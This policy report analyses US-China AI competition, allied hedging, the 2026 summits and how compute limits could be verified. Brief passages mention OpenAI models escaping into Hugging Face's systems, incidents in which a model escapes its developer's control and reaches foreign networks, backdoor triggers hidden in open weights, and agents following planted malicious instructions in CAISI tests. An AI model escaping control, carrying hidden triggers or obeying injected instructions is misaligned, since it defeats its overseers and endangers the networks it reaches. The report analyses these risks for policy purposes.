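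If China limited the release of its models, foreign users would lose a cheap alternative to American ones. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that a limit might also protect China, whose leaders fear that the United States could use strong Chinese models to attack Chinese networks. But releasing open weights has been China's most successful way of winning users abroad, and Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

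Chinese authorities have also told users to remove Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor them. This affected Anthropic little, since it doesn't officially serve China, but it may have hurt Chinese researchers who reached the models through foreign proxies. Controls on people are harder to document, but in early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

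### What the allies objected to

The January 2025 chip framework favoured 18 allies and partners, only ten of which were members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, would have had worse terms than those ten, despite belonging to the same single market. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

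The June 2026 shutdown affected even the closest US allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies using the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, and that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argues that the order did little to limit hacking but made European and Asian customers look for steadier suppliers, though he gives no figures for how many have left. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to keep foreign customers connected, but they still have to obey a government order.

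### The example of GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the shutdown with the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. That possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

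The comparison with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, helps explain why US allies want an alternative to American AI, but it is less useful for judging whether they can build one. Galileo took about 14 years to go from approval to its first services in 2016. However, navigation satellites work for more than a decade, and a phone can use Galileo and GPS together, so Europe could build its system once and then maintain it. A frontier model may be ordinary within a year, so a country that built one would have to start on the next almost immediately.

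### What a middle power can afford

A country that can't match the frontier can still decide where its models run, who sees its data and what its contracts require. These are rough costs from Woodward and Rogoyski:

| What a government could pay for | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
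| Data centres that run models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips for training | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

Running a strong model is affordable. A server with eight H100s costs about $400,000, so five servers, which could hold one copy of Kimi K3, would cost about $2 million. Enough servers for 50 copies would cost about $100 million, plus power, buildings and staff. Fifty copies might be enough for sensitive government work, but not for a whole economy.

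The cost of training frontier models keeps rising. At the slower of the two growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, 2.4 times a year, a frontier training programme would cost more than $4 billion in 2029 if it cost $300 million in 2026. Older abilities become cheaper just as quickly, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined country can therefore build a model roughly as good as last year's best. That would be good enough for much defensive work, such as reading logs and deciding which patches to install first, but attackers might have a better model.

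An even cheaper option is for a government to require notice of changes in its contracts and keep a tested second supplier. But a contract can't oblige an American company to defy a US government order, so a promise from the US government would be more useful than one from the developer.

The largest national AI programmes have increased countries' influence and capacity more than their independence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, with fewer chips in total than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company. India concentrates on models in Indian languages for health and education. About 70 per cent of the national projects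 in a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

### Chinese models as insurance

A country that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. It can also keep its data on its own servers, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes. American companies use these models too. According to MacCarthy, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

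Having a copy of an open-weight Chinese model protects a country better against losing access to a model than against falling behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the country would keep its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro but would have nothing to replace it with as attackers got better models. It would also still need chips, most of which are American designs.

A locally hosted model can still be unsafe, because its developer could have trained it to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger that testers might never find. The risk of outsiders hijacking a model is better documented. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI's parent department wants American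 AI to win, and the models tested are now old, but any government can repeat the test on a newer model and limit what that model may read, send or change.

The US government might also restrict these models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering limits, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked officials to distinguish between a service run from a rival country and published weights run on domestic servers. That distinction makes sense for data, which a local host can keep in the country, but weights on a domestic server could still contain a hidden trigger. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the means to run them, in case download sites have to remove the weights.

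### Why allies still join the controls

Allies have their own reasons to keep advanced chips from China. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles, and in 2024 Dutch intelligence accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into a military network. Controls also slow Chinese competitors of the allies' chip companies.

The controls also depend on US allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never shipped one to China. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. If the United States alone banned sales of etching machines, Chinese factories could buy them from Japan's Tokyo Electron. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan can stop its factories from making chips for blacklisted Chinese designers.

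However, cooperation hurts allied companies that do business in China. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix own factories in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment. Washington began granting that permission a year at a time in 2026. China can also retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in September 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Within weeks, carmakers warned that production could stop, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

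Allies can support the chip controls and still protect themselves against losing access to American AI models. Their role in the controls also gives them bargaining power. The Netherlands, for instance, could offer to keep limiting ASML's sales if Washington agrees to give notice before cutting off a model. But Dutch leverage is limited, because ASML's most advanced machines rely on a light source made in California.

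## Agreements between rivals and how they could be checked

Rivals can make useful agreements without trusting each other if each gains more from keeping an agreement than from breaking it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not aim guns or missile launchers at each other's passing ships. If one navy broke the rule, the other would see it at once and could do the same, so the agreement needed no inspectors.

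The United States and China have common interests in AI. If the OpenAI models that escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had reached a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Both governments also have reason to fear criminals with AI tools. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial talks between the two countries, discusses their shared concern about AI-enabled hacking and biological threats.

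### From a hotline to limits on training

A hotline is the least demanding kind of agreement between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

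Rivals could agree to report AI incidents to each other. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar rule for AI would need to define an incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and reaching a foreign network. A government that reported an incident would be admitting a failure and might reveal what the model could do, so it might keep quiet if the other side hadn't noticed.

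The two countries could also agree to ban particular acts. They would give up little by promising to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because neither government wants to hand those decisions over, but no outsider can see what software runs in a command bunker. A ban on publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills would be easy to check, but China would lose more from it because open-weight models have won its developers users around the world.

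Limits on training are the most demanding agreements. They would slow a race most, but they also most need checking. If one country stopped and another secretly carried on, the second could gain months on the first. In the race models, even countries that dread a catastrophe stop only if each expects the other to stop too.

### The three summits of 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement on gov.cn. They signed no AI agreement, as the headline of Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) suggests. The first of these talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in 2024, led by diplomats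 and technology officials. This time trade negotiators from both sides did most of the coordinating, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

After the September summit, both governments published lists of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel, and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's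 preferred term. The Chinese list still calls it AI. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents specified when the parties should contact each other. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to report.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US government's rule on rented chips, filed three days earlier, took effect the same day. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

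The official Chinese account is narrower. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement on military decisions.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Form |
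|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry list | Written summaries |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry list | Written summaries, without rules for its use |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Government statement | Foreign Ministry list | Promise to write one |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's report | Spoken |
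| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Only Xi's general call for human control | Spoken |

None of this is a treaty, and neither government has published a binding text on AI. The incident channel is the firmest result because both governments put it in writing. The promise about military decisions is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, the earlier promise appeared in both governments' summaries. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the new promise would work.

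The talks have evidently not softened the competition over chips. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne, and said that competition would not affect the military agreement. That may be true of an agreement that requires little of either side. A limit on training would be much harder to separate from the competition, because it would restrict what they are competing over. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

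### Proposals to slow development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

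In November Amodei set out a plan for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If a developer reached that point once a year and did nothing useful during a 75-day wait, each year's progress would take about 20 per cent longer. If it reached that point every four months, progress would take about 60 per cent longer. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

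One objection is that rivals would not stop. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight Chinese model was 93 days behind in early December, so a 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up most of their lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and research and would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. But nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down as a result, and a government that fears losing its lead won't want to test this.

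Another objection is that the rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. The plan covers only frontier developers, so the costs would at first fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. But a newcomer that later reached the frontier would face the same audits with less money. Congress could reduce the established companies' advantage by paying for the tests and choosing the evaluators itself, so that those companies couldn't shape the standards around their own products.

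To answer the first objection, American officials would need to know what Chinese developers were training, and better rules at home wouldn't give them that information. Chinese officials would want to know the same about American developers.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H200 chips about a month. Each country would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors could then compare those declarations with chipmakers' production and sales records. The records would be incomplete, since China may hold around a million smuggled chips.

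No two rivals exchange such declarations today, but some of the information exists. Cloud companies already record how many chips customers use, and for how long, to bill them. A 2023 US order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that the American, European and British schemes all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

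Inspectors would next look for data centres missing from the list. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers, draw about 125 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of large data centres. These methods work much less well on small sites. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could hide.

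Power use also can't show what the chips are doing. Weather simulations and AI training both keep chips busy for weeks, and Ansari found no published measurement of how often someone monitoring power would mistake one for the other. Inspectors visiting declared sites could use location checks and random sampling to confirm that the chips were there, as with exported chips, but they would still have to find out what the chips were running.

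Software can make a good guess at whether a computing job is AI training if the operator cooperates. In one set of tests, a classifier that used data such as power, network traffic and memory use identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 harmless jobs, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises a training run as something else.

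Yonadav Shavit proposes a stricter check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a short code, called a fingerprint, that changes if any of the weights in its memory change. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to show which run each came from. They would then repeat a randomly chosen part of that run and check whether it produced the recorded weights. If a run took 100,000 chips a month, repeating a thousandth of it would take 1,000 chips about three days.

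The method is still at the research stage. Large training runs don't repeat exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting a cheater hide a large one.

A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but the operator can reach them through the chip's built-in software, so they are little protection against a government that wants to cheat. One stronger design would build about 10,000 small security blocks into a chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks with every operation, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless it received a new licence. Ansari estimates that the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, but cites a review that found no working prototype of any such system.

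He cites estimates that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to have it. If work began in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and early 2034. AI may shorten the design work, but old chips would still take years to wear out. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the new hardware everywhere.

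### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control began with objects that are easy to count. The first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check silos and submarines, and it barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

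In some ways, limits on AI would be easier to check than limits on nuclear weapons. A frontier data centre is much larger than a missile silo. The best AI chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, whereas many countries can mine uranium. Hidden chips also lose value as newer ones appear, while plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades.

The most obvious difficulty is that models are easy to copy. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching a country cut it up, but a country could delete a forbidden model in front of them and keep a copy. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, would fit on a single portable drive. A limit on training also does little about existing models, whose owners can improve them with post-training or distillation.

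Better training methods are a harder problem because they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The table shows how long hidden H200s would need to train a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Hidden chips | With today's methods | With the methods of two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 5 weeks |
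| 100,000 | 1 month | 4 days |

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability, so a fixed limit on compute would forbid less over time. At the current pace, the two countries would have to cut the permitted compute to an eighth over two years to keep forbidding the same level of ability. Inspectors who needed six months to find a secret site with 10,000 chips could stop a forbidden training run there today, but in two years the run would finish before they found it. New START's limit on warheads, by contrast, stayed the same for the treaty's whole life. The pace of improvement could slow, and a country that cheated would also have to discover or steal the better methods. Still, an AI treaty would probably need a standing body that could change its limits without a new negotiation each time.

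### What inspectors would learn

Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal information that would help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk often prevents agreements that would otherwise benefit both sides. Their main example is Iraq, where United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

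The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, but an inspection could reveal where its power and cooling are weakest, which would help a rival plan sabotage. Inspectors who repeated part of a training run would also handle the weights and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Nuclear inspectors found partial answers to this problem. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could X-ray part of a missile container leaving the factory, which was enough to tell a banned missile from a permitted one without studying the whole design. Scientists later developed devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light. Inspectors can check that neither side has rigged such a device by having several copies built, choosing one at random for the measurement and taking others apart.

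An AI inspection could work similarly. A sealed computer in the developer's building could repeat the chosen part of the training run and report only whether it matched. Some chips already have protected areas that hide data from the machine's operator and can sign a statement about the software they are running. But in 2025 university researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from such areas in Intel and AMD processors, and a government would have far more time and money. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reliably shows tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break, and nuclear inspectors rely on seals for the same reason.

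Both countries would also have to trust the design. China was already suspicious of Nvidia's H20, and it would hardly accept a meter that only Americans understood. Engineers from both countries could examine an open design together, though they would need to check that the factory had followed the design.

Military data centres would be the hardest to include in an agreement. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors near computers that process intelligence or plan operations, but exempting these sites would leave a large gap. A data centre with ten thousand H100 chips draws about 12.5 megawatts and could fit among the other buildings on a large base.
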